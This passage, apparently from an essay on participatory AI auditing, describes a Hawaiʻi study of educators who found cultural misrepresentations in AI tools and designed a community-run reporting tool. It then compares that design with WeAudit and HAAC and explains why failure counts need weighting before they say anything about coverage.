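WeAudit and HAAC both start from a general process and invite users into it, while *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the users' concerns. In March 2025, the researchers held four one-hour workshops at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu with 22 educators, 15 of whom had already used AI in their teaching. Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

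The educators described five kinds of cultural misrepresentation. AI tools got facts wrong, as when ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui. The tools also gave a tourist's view of the islands, told history from a Western perspective, left out the variety of people who live there, and made Hawaiian culture look like a thing of the past.

Participants did not all recognise the same problems. The researchers showed each group a maths puzzle in which ChatGPT had children in Honolulu picking pineapples. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop saw no bias. Participants in that workshop had also never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn wrongly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another group predicted that new arrivals from the mainland would use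 such a picture "without thinking twice". The maths puzzle also has no whole-number answer, since one child would have to pick 4.8 pineapples. Someone checking either the history or the arithmetic could easily miss the problem with the other.

The educators proposed three kinds of tool. One would show which perspectives an answer includes and which it leaves out. Another would let teachers and students flag bad answers, partly so that children learn to question what they read. The most distinctive would trace a source back to its author, then to the author's teacher, and so on. One participant explained that without knowing who someone's teacher was, "you wouldn't trust it". Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the person who tells them, so an ordinary fact-checker would have no single correct version to compare an answer with.

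Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension. A teacher could use it to look up sources related to an answer, report a problem to a shared database, and see what others had reported. More experienced members of the community would review cases that a newcomer was unsure about. The database would stay under local control because participants feared that outsiders would misuse cultural material.

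Nobody has built or tested this design. Linking a chatbot's answer to its sources is an unsolved technical problem, and the educators did not agree on who should run the system. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The participants were volunteers who stayed after school to talk about AI, and they did not include students or the community elders whose knowledge the tool would rely on.

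### How the three compare

| | WeAudit | HAAC | Hawaiʻi design (not built) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Steers users towards neglected subjects | Each auditor tries more strategies and products | Concentrates on one community's concerns |
| Quality of judgement | Other people rate each report | The auditor decides after seeing an agent's opinion | Experienced members review doubtful cases |
| Reproducibility | Keeps prompts and images, but the same prompt can give new images | Keeps whole conversations, but practitioners still wanted a way to replay them | Would keep reports and sources |
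| Use to those who repair the system | Ten practitioners found the reports actionable | Four practitioners wanted more evidence first | Little, because it mainly helps teachers |

WeAudit has the best safeguard against a single person's mistake, and HAAC produces better records. A team could combine the two, for example by having a second person judge each HAAC conversation before seeing the agent's opinion. This would take more time, but the agents save some by drafting the reports.

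The Hawaiʻi design's low score in the last row is partly deliberate. Its users rarely talked about getting a company to improve its model. They wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI at all, and they could act on either decision the same day. But a teacher in another state would still get the same bad answer unless somebody also sent the report to the developer.

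### Why a count of failures is not coverage

HAAC's students found 51 failures with the agents and 11 without, but the group as a whole covered every type of failure and every strategy in both sessions. The agents led more students to try the less common strategies, which is useful because two people who try a strategy will usually learn more than one person does.

Counts can be even more misleading when auditors test different areas. Suppose two teams audit an online shop's chatbot. Each team draws a random sample of real customers' questions in each area it tests.

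| Area | Share of real questions | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and household goods | 80% | Not tested | 2 failures in 100 |
| Electronics | 18% | Not tested | 10 failures in 100 |
| Health products | 2% | 12 failures in 200 | Not tested |
| Total | 100% | 12 failures in 200 | 12 failures in 200 |

Both audits found 12 failures and have a failure rate of 6 percent. Audit A covers 2 percent of what customers ask, and Audit B covers 98 percent but leaves out the area where bad advice is most likely to injure someone. Neither total is a good estimate of how often the chatbot fails in real use. For that, the teams have to combine their results and weight each area by its share of the questions:

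0.80 × 2% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.02 × 6% ≈ 3.5%

If the shop receives 100,000 questions a month, this comes to about 3,500 failures, of which only 120 concern health products. The shop may still want to fix those 120 first.

The calculation works only because the teams sampled real questions. Like the DEF CON participants, HAAC's students were trying to provoke failures, so a company can't use their 14.2 percent figure to estimate how many customers get a bad answer. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on how testers provoke, sample and score the answers as well as on the model. The rate can predict harm in real use only if the test questions represent that use.

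A lack of observed failures needs equally careful interpretation. HAAC sorts attempts into eight types of failure and eleven named strategies, which makes 88 combinations. If 310 attempts were spread evenly, each combination would get fewer than four. If four attempts at one combination found no failures, the true failure rate for that combination could still be above 50 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A dashboard should therefore distinguish areas that auditors have tested thoroughly from those they have barely tested, even if neither shows any failures.

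IndieLabel, the tool from Lam and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because its predictions cover a whole set of comments, not just the ones a user happened to try. But the set may leave out the kinds of comment that matter to that user.

How organisers reward auditors could also affect coverage. The Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes plans to pay WeAudit users without technical training, in a scheme inspired by bug bounties. Payment would be fairer than relying on volunteers. But if pay depends on the number of failures found, people will tend to keep testing whatever is easiest to break. Paying for time, with a bonus for work on neglected subjects, would give them a reason to test other areas.
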